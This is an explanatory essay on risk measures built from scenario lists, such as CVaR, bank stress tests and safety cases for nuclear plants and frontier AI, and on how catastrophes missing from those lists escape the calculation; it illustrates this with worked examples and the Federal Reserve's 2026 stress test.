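# Risk measures built on lists of scenarios, and the catastrophes missing from the lists

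## What it means for a risk measure to depend on a list

Risk assessment is the attempt to work out what could go wrong with an activity, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. Banks do it for their trading books, engineers for reactors and aircraft, and AI companies for the models they train. The methods differ a good deal, but in most of them people or a computer program first produce a set of possible events, and the assessors then work through it. A catastrophe missing from the set has no effect on the result, however likely or harmful it is.

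The best-known definition of risk of this kind comes from nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario (a described or simulated state of the world), its probability, and the resulting loss in money, lives or some other unit. Together, the scenarios make up the scenario set. Probability here means a degree of belief rather than an observed frequency, because nobody has frequencies for events that have never happened. For Kaplan and Garrick, the finished table is the risk, provided it contains every scenario the analysts can think of.

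### Three methods that use lists

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. It builds on value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability. Suppose a bank has 1,000 equally likely outcomes for next month's trading. VaR at 1% is roughly where the ten worst begin, and CVaR is the average of those ten. Bankers also call CVaR expected shortfall, and the international banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) define it as the average of "all potential losses" beyond VaR. In practice, a bank can average only the losses that its data or simulator produced. Mathematicians like CVaR because it is a coherent risk measure, which means, among other things, that the risk of two positions combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks, a property VaR lacks.

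A stress test calculates how an institution would fare in one or a few severe scenarios set in advance, such as a deep recession with a crash in house prices, usually without assigning them probabilities. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international banking rules, uses the term for anything from changing a single input to scenarios that cover a whole bank. The term also includes the reverse stress test, in which a bank assumes it has failed and searches for scenarios that would cause the failure.

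A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It normally rests on a hazard log, a record of the hazards engineers have identified and how they have dealt with each. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI systems could write them too. In AI, the list often consists of threat models, which describe who or what could cause a harm and by what steps. Each developer's safety framework, its published policy on catastrophic risk, determines which threat models the developer assesses.

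### Listed and unlisted loss

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the large US assessment of nuclear accidents published in 1975, made an objection that applies to all three methods. The true list of scenarios is infinite, they argued, and any analysis is finite, so the danger lies in whatever the analysts failed to think of. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added a row to the table. They called it "other", and by definition it holds every scenario that appears nowhere else. With that row in place, and provided no event falls into two rows at once, the expected loss splits into two parts:

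expected loss = (p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ) + u × m

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the listed scenarios and x₁ to xₙ are their losses. The unlisted probability, u, is the total probability of everything outside the set, and m is the average loss if an unlisted event occurs. Invented figures for a warehouse show how the two parts can compare.

| Scenario | Probability in a year | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
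|---|---|---|---|
| Small fire | 10% | £1 million | £100,000 |
| Flood | 2% | £10 million | £200,000 |
| Major fire | 0.5% | £40 million | £200,000 |
| Anything not listed | 0.1% | £2 billion | £2,000,000 |

In all other years nothing happens. The owner who adds up only the listed rows gets an expected loss of £500,000 a year, but the real figure is £2.5 million. Unlisted events are 125 times less likely than listed ones in this example, yet they account for four fifths of the expected loss.

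Expected loss is a crude summary because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same average. Kaplan and Garrick disliked it for that reason and preferred a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of damage. But the split between listed and omitted scenarios does not depend on the choice of summary, since a scenario left off the list is missing from the curve as well.

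All three methods usually set u × m to zero without an explicit step in the calculation. CVaR does this through its weights. If a bank gives each of 1,000 simulated outcomes a weight of one in a thousand, the weights add up to one, and no probability remains for anything else. A stress test has no weights, but supervisors and managers decide how much capital is enough by looking at losses in the chosen scenarios, so a loss that would arise only in some other scenario cannot affect their decision.

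A safety case implicitly assigns zero probability to unlisted hazards when it moves from "we have dealt with each of these hazards" to "the system is safe enough". Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case whose objective is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The case argues that the system lacks each of a set of dangerous capabilities. Even if every one of those claims is true, the system misses its objective by a factor of ten if a route to mass death outside the set has a probability of one in a million per year. The sketch does address completeness by including an externally verified risk identification report in its evidence, but that report may not be enough to support a claim of one in ten million.

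*Scenario-based Risk Evaluation* (Wang and Ziegel, 2018) defines this dependence exactly. It treats a scenario as a whole probability model, for instance "markets as they behave in a crisis". A risk measure is based on a set of such scenarios if it gives the same score to any two losses that have the same distribution under every scenario in the set. Two portfolios might differ only in one event, which wipes out one and leaves the other unharmed. If every scenario in the set gives that event zero probability, any measure based on the set must score the two portfolios equally.

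Safety margins do not fix this. Under the Basel rules for market risk, as Wang and Ziegel describe them, a bank uses the larger of its current risk figure and 1.5 times its 60-day average. The multiplier helps if the listed losses are somewhat too small. But if a position loses money in no listed scenario, its risk figure is zero, and multiplying it by 1.5 does not change that.

The scenarios missing from a list can account for most of the risk. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers construct accident sequences and add up their probabilities. Everett and Dezfuli (2018) point out in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that this arithmetic implicitly treats the set of sequences as complete. Early in the Space Shuttle programme, such an analysis identified only a small fraction of the risk that the Shuttle's later history revealed. The sequences it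 missed tended to involve organisational failings or unintended interactions between parts. On *Columbia*, for example, insulating foam from the fuel tank punctured the edge of a wing.

Drawing on a workshop of 22 AI specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds, because any model covers a narrow selection of scenarios. That makes the estimates useful for comparing precautions but poor for certifying that a system is safe. The total is a lower bound only if the numbers for the listed scenarios are right. Overcautious figures can push it above the true risk, and Everett and Dezfuli's equations allow for this.

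Kaplan and Garrick argued that an incomplete risk analysis is not by itself a reason to reject reactors, because whatever society builds instead will also need a risk analysis, and that one will be incomplete too. They are right, but the risk from unlisted scenarios need not be the same size for every option. There is good reason to expect it to be larger for a new technology than for one with decades of accidents behind it, since those accidents have already revealed many of the ways the older technology can fail.

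### Three kinds of omission

A catastrophe can be missing from a list because nobody drawing it up thought of it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who had no reason to fear his own mailbox, into which someone had put a rattlesnake. Whoever put the snake there knew about the danger, even though the man did not. Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, distinguished events that others know about but the assessors do not from events that are unknown to everyone. Consulting more people can help assessors learn of hazards like the snake, but not of hazards that no one has yet conceived.

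Other catastrophes are missing because the assessors considered them and left them out. They may have judged an event too unlikely or outside the scope of the exercise. Sometimes nobody knows how to handle it. In draft guidance, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recognises that analysts have identified some factors they have no agreed method for including.

The Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Black Swans* (2017), a report on surprises in the offshore industry, describes a hazard that engineers confidently excluded. Until about 1960 they accepted that natural gas could not explode in the open air, and they had experiments that seemed to prove it. Those experiments had used too little gas, and later trials with larger volumes showed that every hydrocarbon gas can explode there. The report also warns about the word "negligible". An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 on one installation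 has a probability of about 1 in 100 across a hundred installations, so the industry as a whole should not cross it off the list, even though each operator reasonably can.

The remaining kind of omission is harder to spot because the event is on the list, but with the wrong severity, the wrong cause or the wrong links to other events. For example, a family may keep an electric pump for floods and candles for power cuts, but if a storm causes both at once, the pump has no power. A blowout, the uncontrolled escape of oil and gas from a well, is an obvious entry in any offshore risk analysis. But the blowout that destroyed the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010 involved a combination of failures that the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association thinks was probably on nobody's list. The crew misread a pressure test and missed signs in the data that fluid was entering the well, the equipment for diverting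 gas could not handle the flow, and the valve meant to cut and seal the pipe failed to seal it.

A misdescribed event belongs in the unlisted part of the equation even though its name appears in the listed part. Kaplan and Garrick noted that a row such as "pipe break" covers a family of breaks of different sizes. If the row gives the damage from a typical break, the worst break is in effect unlisted. Aven's scheme groups events judged to have negligible probability with the two sorts of unknown, but has no separate class for misdescribed events. They deserve one because they need a different remedy. More brainstorming doesn't help with a hazard that is already in the log, and a reviewer who checks the log for blowouts will find them there and look no further.

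### Sampled lists and curated lists

Some scenario sets are samples, such as records of past market days or the output of a simulator. Others are curated, meaning that people wrote them. Finance uses both. Wang and Ziegel describe how the Basel rules use expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of cases, where the bank fits its model to the most severe twelve months in a record that must go back at least to 2007. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange has set the deposits it requires from traders using a portfolio's largest loss over several specified hypothetical scenarios.

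The distinction matters because statisticians can bound how much probability a sample is likely to have missed, provided the draws are independent and come from the same process that will generate the future. These bounds loosen quickly for rare events. No formula can bound the probability of a scenario missing from a list of forty that twelve experts wrote down, and Jackson and colleagues found no objective criteria for when a scenario set is sufficient. However, experts can list events that have never happened, which historical data cannot include.

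Simulators look like the first sort of list but often behave like the second. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of random trials from probability distributions that may come from expert judgement. The sampling guarantee then covers only the model, so if its builders left out a way for the system to fail, running more trials will not produce it.

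### Why omission matters most for catastrophes

Everyday losses happen often enough to get onto a list soon, but most catastrophes do not. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, constant and independent from year to year, is absent from a fifty-year record about 95% of the time. Later experience may not expose the gap either. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records, but the AI catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not occurred, and waiting for them to test the model would defeat its purpose.

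Size makes this worse, as the warehouse showed, and so does the smallness of the probabilities that assessors report for the worst events. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked through a report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. That number holds only if the report's argument is sound. An omitted scenario is one way for it to be unsound, and a mistaken theory or a slip in the arithmetic are others. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, and the laws of probability give:

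P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening when the argument is flawed, that possibility alone contributes a probability of one in a million, so the true probability is about a thousand times the reported one. One in a thousand is, if anything, too low a chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals.

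Doubt about an argument can lower a middling probability estimate as easily as raise it. An estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so allowing for errors in the argument nearly always raises it. This correction hardly matters for common risks, where it might turn 10% into 10.001%, or for risks with low stakes. Ord and colleagues would not bother with an extra one in a million chance of a house fire, but an extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths is a thousand expected deaths.

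## How CVaR is calculated, and where an unlisted loss disappears

CVaR has the most exact mathematics of the three methods, so we can follow a missing loss through the calculation and find the step where it drops out. Suppose a bank simulates 1,000 equally likely outcomes for next month. It loses £100 million in ten of them and breaks even in the other 990.

### VaR and CVaR defined

Both measures need a confidence level, α, which is usually 90%, 95% or 99%. VaR is the smallest amount c for which the probability of losing no more than c is at least α:

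VaR(L) = min { c : P(L ≤ c) ≥ α }

L is the uncertain loss, with gains counted as negative losses. VaR "at 1%" is the same as VaR at the 99% confidence level.

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, defined CVaR as the average loss, given that the loss is at least as large as VaR:

CVaR(L) = E[ L | L ≥ VaR(L) ]

E stands for a probability-weighted average and the vertical bar for "given that". This definition assumes that losses vary smoothly. On a list of separate scenarios, the cut-off for the worst 1% can fall in the middle of one, so Rockafellar and Uryasev extended the definition in a follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. The extended definition averages over exactly the worst 1−α of the probability, splitting a scenario if necessary. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional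 Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, give an example with six equally likely scenarios and a confidence level of 7/12. The tail has probability 5/12, which is two and a half scenarios, so CVaR counts the two worst in full and the third worst at half weight.

The invented bank's worst 1% of outcomes are the ten bad ones, so its 99% CVaR is 100. Its 99% VaR is zero, because it has a 99% chance of losing nothing. At 99.5%, both measures are 100.

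If one of the ten bad outcomes instead costs 10,000, the 99.5% VaR is still 100, because VaR depends only on where the tail begins. The 99.5% CVaR averages the worst five outcomes, so it rises to (10,000 + 4 × 100)/5 = 2,080. This sensitivity to the size of extreme losses is the main practical argument for CVaR. Sarykalin and colleagues mention traders who sell options without an offsetting position, which exposes them to a very small chance of an extremely high loss that VaR may not reflect.

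They also point out that CVaR depends heavily on the far tail, where data are thinnest, and that it can perform worse than VaR on new data if the model of the tail is wrong.

### The minimisation formula

CVaR owes much of its popularity to a formula that makes it easy to minimise. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that nobody needs to find VaR first:

CVaR(L) = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / (1 − α) }

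We can think of c as money set aside in advance. Then max(L − c, 0) is the shortfall, the part of the loss that this money doesn't cover. Dividing the average shortfall by 1 − α means that at 99%, each pound of it adds a hundred pounds to the total. CVaR is the lowest total that any c can give, and VaR is the c that gives it (the smallest, if there are several).

With N equally likely scenarios and losses L₁ to L_N, the average becomes a sum:

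c + [max(L₁ − c, 0) + … + max(L_N − c, 0)] / ((1 − α)N)

For the bank, (1 − α)N is 10. Setting aside 50 leaves ten shortfalls of 50, which add 500/10 = 50, so the total is 100. Setting aside 120 leaves no shortfall, but the total is 120. The minimum is 100, and every c from 0 to 100 gives it. The smallest of these is 0, the bank's 99% VaR.

An investor can use the same formula to choose a portfolio. Let x₁ to xₙ be the shares of the money in each of n assets. In scenario k the portfolio loses L_k(x), which is minus the sum of each share times that asset's return. To remove the awkward "max", Rockafellar and Uryasev gave every scenario an extra variable, u_k, that stands for its shortfall:

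minimise c + (u₁ + … + u_N) / ((1 − α)N)

subject to

- u_k ≥ 0 and u_k ≥ L_k(x) − c, for every scenario k from 1 to N;
- x₁ to xₙ are at least zero and add up to 1;
- the expected return is at least R, a target the investor chooses.

The computer picks the shares, c and every u_k together. Every formula here is a sum of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, so the problem is a linear programme, a type that standard software solves quickly even when it is very large.

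Rockafellar and Uryasev tested this method on a fund dividing its money among the S&P 500, long-term US government bonds and small-company shares. They drew the returns from a joint normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several assets. Under that assumption, and if the return target is binding, the portfolio with the lowest CVaR also has the lowest variance, so they could check their answer against an older method. This is a good test of the optimiser, but it can't show whether real returns follow a bell curve.

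The method can use random samples generated by a program, so it does not need a formula for the distribution of returns. But the optimiser uses only those samples, so a catastrophe missing from them has no u_k and no constraint. The investor can take on any amount of exposure to it without changing the calculated CVaR. A later section covers how this affects the portfolios that optimisers choose.

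### The coherence axioms

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have. Here ρ is the measure, and L and M are two uncertain losses.

- Monotonicity: if L is never larger than M, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(M).
- Translation invariance: adding a certain loss a adds exactly that much risk, so ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles its risk, and in general ρ(tL) = tρ(L) for any positive t.
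- Subadditivity: combining positions never adds risk, so ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M).

VaR fails the last axiom. Suppose a bank makes two independent loans, each with a 4% chance of defaulting and losing the bank 100. Each loan alone has a 95% VaR of zero, because default is less likely than 5%. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. A bank that judged risk by VaR would think it safer to keep the loans in separate subsidiaries. The 95% CVaR is 80 for each loan and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the 160 obtained by adding the two separately. CVaR satisfies all four axioms at every confidence level.

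The axioms that define a "coherent" risk measure constrain how it treats the losses it is given, but they don't require the list of losses to be complete. A measure that returns the loss in one chosen scenario and ignores all the others satisfies all four axioms. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, rightly objects that planning around a single best guess of the future "puts all the eggs in one basket", but the axioms do not rule this out.

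### CVaR as a worst case over reweightings

There is another way to calculate CVaR, which mathematicians call its dual form. Let p_k be the listed probability of scenario k, and let a pessimist replace these with new probabilities q_k:

CVaR(L) = max over q of { q₁L₁ + … + q_N L_N }

subject to q₁ + … + q_N = 1 and 0 ≤ q_k ≤ p_k / (1 − α)

The pessimist makes the expected loss as large as possible, but may multiply any scenario's probability by at most 1/(1 − α), which is 100 at the 99% level. In the bank's case, the pessimist raises the probability of each of the ten bad outcomes from 0.001 to 0.1. Their probabilities then add up to 1, and the expected loss is 100, as before.

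An unlisted loss disappears at this step because its probability under the list is zero, and multiplying zero by a hundred, or by any larger number, still gives zero.

Even a worst-case analysis can miss losses in the same way. Rockafellar notes that when there are infinitely many possible states, the "worst case" technically means the worst after ignoring sets of states with probability zero.

In a simulation, an event can have zero weight because the model rules it out, or because the model allows it but no draw happened to produce it. More draws help in the second case, and so does importance sampling, which Deo and Murthy (2023) explain in *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks*. The analyst draws from an altered distribution in which severe losses are more common, then corrects for this by multiplying each result by its original probability density divided by its altered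 one. If the original model gives an event zero density, the correction multiplies it by zero, so the event adds nothing no matter how often the analyst simulates it.

### From 100 to 1,090

Suppose now that the bank has overlooked an event with a probability of 0.001 that would cost it 10,000. The listed outcomes together have a probability of 0.999 rather than 1. The true worst 1% consists of the overlooked event plus 0.009 of probability from the outcomes that lose 100:

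CVaR = (0.001 × 10,000 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = 1,090

The ten bad outcomes now have a probability of 0.000999 each, so the 0.009 covers nine of them and, under the splitting rule, a small part of the tenth. The bank reports a CVaR of 100, but the correct figure is 1,090, almost eleven times as large. Even 1,090 would not cover the loss if the event occurred, because CVaR averages the bad cases and most of them are much milder.

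More generally, an overlooked event with probability u (no more than 1%) and loss m (no less than 100) raises this bank's CVaR by u × (m − 100)/0.01. If the event costing 10,000 had a probability of one in a million, CVaR would rise by only about 1, and the omission would not be a concern. A one-in-a-million event would have to cost about a million to double CVaR. As with the warehouse, the product of probability and loss matters, but CVaR at 99% multiplies it by a hundred.

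Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2015), in *Scenario generation for single-period portfolio selection problems with tail risk measures*, studied what happens when analysts use detailed scenarios only for the outcomes they think can produce tail losses and collapse everything else into one average outcome. If the analysts identify the tail outcomes correctly, the averaging doesn't change VaR or CVaR. If they miss part of the tail, both measures come out too low, under mild assumptions. The bank has made this kind of mistake by, in effect, assigning the catastrophe's probability to mostly harmless outcomes.

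### Generalised scenarios

The pessimist in the dual form cannot add a scenario to the list because the calculation starts from a single distribution. Not every coherent risk measure has this restriction. Each coherent measure equals the largest expected loss over some set of probability distributions, a classical result that *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, by Ang, Sun and Yao, develops in more detail. For CVaR, the set contains only reweightings of the original list, but the axioms permit other sets. Rockafellar suggests that the distribution an analyst starts with may be "just a way to begin".

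Artzner and colleagues call each distribution in such a set a generalised scenario. An ordinary scenario, such as "share prices fall by 30%", is the special case that puts all the probability on one state of the world. A generalised scenario can spread the probability over many states, including some that the bank's own model gives zero probability.

Wang and Ziegel's scenario-based risk measures build on the same idea. They depend on a loss only through its distribution under each chosen scenario. One of them, Max-ES, calculates expected shortfall, or CVaR, under every distribution in the set and takes the largest. If the invented bank adds a second distribution, in which the overlooked event has a probability of 0.001, its expected shortfall is 100 under the first distribution and 1,090 under the second, so Max-ES is 1,090. The bank's staff do not have to agree that the event is that likely,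 as long as one distribution in the set includes it.

This helps with catastrophes that assessors have considered and dismissed as too unlikely, because a single dissenting distribution is enough to include them in the calculation. A catastrophe that nobody has thought of is still left out, since somebody has to write the distribution. Wang and Ziegel observe that every risk measure is trivially based on the set of all possible distributions. A set that large would distinguish any two different losses. But those distributions are defined over a given collection of states, so the bank would still have to decide which states to include.

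Wang and Ziegel explain that the Basel market risk rule about the most severe twelve months amounts to a Max-ES, the highest expected shortfall across the distributions from every one-year window in the record. An event that occurred in none of those windows is missing from every distribution, so it cannot affect the maximum.

The rules also include an adjustment that goes beyond the record. The bank calculates expected shortfall separately for interest rates, shares, currencies, commodities and credit spreads, then adds the five results, as if the worst losses in all five always happened together. It averages this sum with the ordinary figure, so a sum of 120 and an ordinary figure of 80 would give 100. This offers some protection against misjudged links between listed events, like the flood and the power cut caused by the same storm, because nobody has to have seen or imagined the combination.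 The size of the loss within each class still comes from the record.

### Raising the confidence level

An obvious response to a worry about catastrophes is to look further into the tail. For the invented bank, this makes the discrepancy worse.

| Confidence level | CVaR from the list | CVaR with the overlooked event |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 220 |
| 99% | 100 | 1,090 |
| 99.5% | 100 | 2,080 |
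| 99.9% | 100 | 10,000 |

The listed figure stops at 100 because the list contains nothing worse. Anderson, Xu and Zhang prove more generally, in *Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, that as α approaches 1, CVaR approaches the worst loss in the range the distribution covers. With a sample of N draws, the estimate already equals the largest loss in the sample for any α above 1 − 1/N. Their proof has to exclude isolated points, meaning single states with zero probability, because such a point can raise the worst case without changing CVaR.

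A higher confidence level also uses fewer of the bank's scenarios. Deo and Murthy show that the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α), so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten times as many. With 1,000 scenarios, a 99.9% CVaR is calculated from only one of them.

In a small demonstration, Anderson and colleagues look for the x that minimises the worst case of 6x² + y, where y is drawn from a truncated bell curve between −5 and 5. The answer is x = 0, because x has no influence on y. They try 100 values of x, with 2,000 draws of y for each. Choosing x by the largest value drawn gives poor answers, because that maximum varies by chance from one x to the next. Choosing by 95% CVaR gets closer to zero, and does so more reliably over 200 repetitions. So a lower confidence level can lead to better decisions even for someone who cares only about the worst case. But it does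 not reveal the worst case, because the largest of 2,000 draws of y is typically about 3.4, well short of 5.

### Distributionally robust versions

Distributionally robust methods are a more sophisticated remedy, which allows for the possibility that the listed distribution may be wrong. They calculate the risk under every distribution within some distance r of the listed one and report the worst result. The losses they can find depend on how they measure distance.

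One common choice is relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For listed probabilities p_k and alternatives q_k, it is

D = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + … + q_N ln(q_N/p_N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If an alternative gives any probability to an event whose listed probability is zero, the formula divides by zero and the distance is infinite. No finite r lets that alternative in, so the set contains only reweightings of the list. For the bank, moving all the probability onto the ten bad outcomes costs ln 100, or about 4.6. A radius larger than 4.6 allows more elaborate reweightings, but none with an expected loss above 100. The worst-case CVaR is also 100, whatever the radius.

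Some other divergences give a finite distance to distributions that include new events. One comes from swapping p and q in the formula. Another is total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. With total variation, a radius of 0.001 is enough to include the bank's overlooked event. But it also includes every other event in the model's range at that probability, however large the loss, so if losses have no upper limit, the calculated risk has none either. Software that stores only a weight for each listed scenario still can't include new events, whichever divergence it uses.

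Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the probability moves. To compare two distributions, multiply each amount of probability by the distance it must move to turn one distribution into the other, and add the results. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any way of moving the probability can achieve. Suppose the bank measures distance as the difference between losses. Moving one bad outcome with probability 0.001 from a loss of 100 to a loss of 10,000 gives a total of 0.001 × 9,900 = 9.9. With r = 9.9, the set therefore includes a distribution whose 99% CVaR is 1,090, and no distribution in the set has a higher one.

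So Wasserstein sets can include distributions with losses that are on no list, but whether the worst-case CVaR is high enough depends on r. With r = 0.1 it is only 110, and a bank that has never thought of the event has no particular reason to pick r = 9.9.

In most applications, the distance is between states of the world rather than between losses, so the bank has to work out what it would lose in the new states. Suppose each scenario records a monthly change in share prices, and the largest listed fall is 25%. A Wasserstein set can include a fall of 60%. The bank's pricing model will estimate a loss for that fall, but the estimate may be far too small if the model assumes that exchanges stay open and trading partners keep paying. The set then includes the crash with the wrong severity, much like the blowout in an offshore hazard log.

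No radius is large enough to include a cyberattack that stops the bank from making payments, because the scenarios describe only changes in share prices. The bank can add a variable for cyberattacks, along with an estimate of what they would cost, once somebody there has thought of them.

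## Who writes the scenarios, and why catastrophes are left off

In the official 2026 US stress test, 32 large banks all faced the same hypothetical recession that the Federal Reserve wrote. It normally uses the results to help decide how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Few other scenario lists have such direct consequences, and the Federal Reserve publishes unusually full accounts of how it writes this one.

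### How the Federal Reserve builds its scenario

After the financial crisis, Congress ordered an annual stress test in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Staff economists at the Federal Reserve Board draft the scenarios, and the Board's seven governors approve them. In the staff memo *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability of the Board's stress*, Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked the governors to publish each year's draft around 15 October, take comments for at least 30 days and finalize it by 15 February. The Board followed roughly that timetable for the 2026 test.

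The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) contains a baseline scenario, close to professional forecasts, and a "severely adverse" one. Each gives quarterly values for 28 variables up to early 2029. Sixteen are for the United States and include growth, unemployment, inflation, interest rates, and the prices of shares, houses and commercial property. The other twelve are growth, inflation and the dollar exchange rate for the euro area, the United Kingdom, Japan and developing Asia. A war or a pandemic can enter a scenario only through its effect on these variables.

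The severely adverse scenario should resemble the US recessions since the Second World War, an approach that the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) calls the "recession approach". The staff begin with unemployment, because other measures of the economy tend to move with it. Unemployment must rise by 3 to 5 percentage points, or to 10% if that is higher. It was 4.5% at the end of 2025, and a five-point rise would have taken it only to 9.5%, so the 10% minimum applied.

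The rule for house prices requires their ratio to disposable income to fall by at least 25%, or by more if needed to reach its low point after the 2007–09 crisis. In the 2026 scenario, this meant that house prices fell by about 30%.

Until recently these were the only two variables with numerical rules. In October 2025 the Board proposed rules for seven more: share prices, share-price volatility, commercial property prices, two government bond yields, and the extra interest that mortgage borrowers and lower-rated companies pay. The rule for shares makes the test harsher after a boom. If share prices rose by g over the past year, then

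fall in the scenario = 50% + min(10%, g/2)

and if they dropped, the Board subtracts the second term instead of adding it. In the 2026 scenario, shares fall by about 58%, which is what the formula gives after a rise of about 16%. A small economic model now supplies growth, incomes, inflation and short-term interest rates. Staff used to adjust the output of a similar model by judgement. The Board had not yet adopted the new rules when it settled the 2026 scenario in February, but the scenario was consistent with them.

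A comparison that the Federal Reserve (2026) published with its June results shows that these methods produce a similar story each year.

| Variable | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | up 5.9 points, to 10% | up 5.5 points, to 10% |
| Economic output | down 7.8% | down 4.6% |
| House prices | down 33% | down 30% |
| Commercial property prices | down 30% | down 39% |
| 3-month government rate | down 4.3 points, to 0.1% | down 3.6 points, to 0.1% |
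| 10-year government yield | down 3.3 points, to 1.0% | down 1.8 points, to 2.3% |

Eight banks with large trading operations also face a global market shock, a sudden change in market prices that hits their trading positions at the start of the scenario. The shock has had more than 20,000 components, and Aiken and colleagues proposed cutting them to about 2,300. In the 2026 shock, traders come to expect lasting inflation and government bond yields rise sharply, whereas yields fall in the recession. The shock therefore adds some variety, but the other 24 banks faced no comparable rise in yields. Ten banks must also show how they would cope with the default of their largest counterparty, the trading partner whose failure would cost them most.

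The Federal Reserve runs all this through 21 models to project each bank's capital over nine quarters. Each bank's stress capital buffer, an amount it must hold on top of the basic minimum, is then

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

with a floor of 2.5%. The ratios measure capital as a share of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. A bank that starts at 12%, sinks to 9% and plans dividends worth 0.5% gets a buffer of 3.5%. Only the severely adverse scenario enters this formula, so in a normal year a single scenario sets the requirement. The 2026 results are an exception. In February the Federal Reserve (2026) froze existing buffers until 2027, so that it could first consider public comments on its models.

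### One scenario or several

The Board adopted the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). According to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, banks with large trading books will go through two market shocks a year, and the larger loss will count. This is the principle behind Max-ES, and it is an improvement because a second shock can reveal a loss that the first one misses but cannot reduce the loss that counts.

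The other main change works against this. From 2028, a bank's buffer will depend on the average of its last two annual results. The Federal Reserve expects the reforms to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements. But suppose one year's scenario exposes a weakness and the bank loses four percentage points of capital, after losing only two in the previous year's scenario. Its buffer will reflect a loss of three, so a danger that appears in only one year's scenario counts half as much.

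Public consultation has not so far widened the list. According to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes to the Proposed 2026 Stress* (2026), the draft scenarios received five comments, and none proposed a fundamentally different type of scenario. One commenter called the recession too severe and implausible. A commenter also objected that the share-price rule allows a fall of 60%, well beyond that of 2007–09. The Board answered that shares had fallen by 46% in the recessions of 1973 and 2001 and by 48% in the financial crisis, and that its scenarios may go beyond historical experience, and it kept the rule's result. It also conceded that fixing the overall severity in this way "deemphasizes salient risks" in any one year, in return for predictability. The argument was mostly about how bad the recession should be and hardly addressed whether the next crisis will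 be a recession.

Michael Barr, who cast the vote against the reforms, argued for additional exploratory scenarios in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing* (2023), when he was the Federal Reserve's head of supervision. Banking Dive reported that these scenarios would not affect the buffer. By 2025 he had gone further, proposing in a speech to separate the stress test from binding capital requirements altogether, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Recommends Alternative to Proposed Stress Test Changes*. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the campaign group Better Markets, takes a similar view. According to 鲍, he told reporters that supervisors should use the test as a flexible tool for finding weaknesses and challenging banks' assumptions.

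Barr and Appel have a point. When a scenario determines how much money a bank must raise, the bank can reasonably demand that it be predictable and fair, and those demands push its authors towards last year's recession. A test with no such consequence can be stranger. The drawback is that a bank can also ignore it more easily. (Barr and the industry disagree as well about how much to publish in advance, which a later section covers.)

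### Accidents a nuclear plant must survive

Nuclear regulators also work from a written list of "design-basis accidents", which a plant must withstand without losing the equipment that protects the public. For water-cooled reactors, the classic example is a sudden break in the largest pipe carrying coolant. US rules require designers to show that if this pipe breaks and one safety component also fails, emergency cooling will keep the metal casing of the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). For natural hazards such as floods, designers start with the most severe event on record in the area and add a margin because the records are short.

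A design basis gives engineers a definite target and inspectors something they can check. Anything worse is "beyond design basis", and for decades regulators asked for much less preparation for it.

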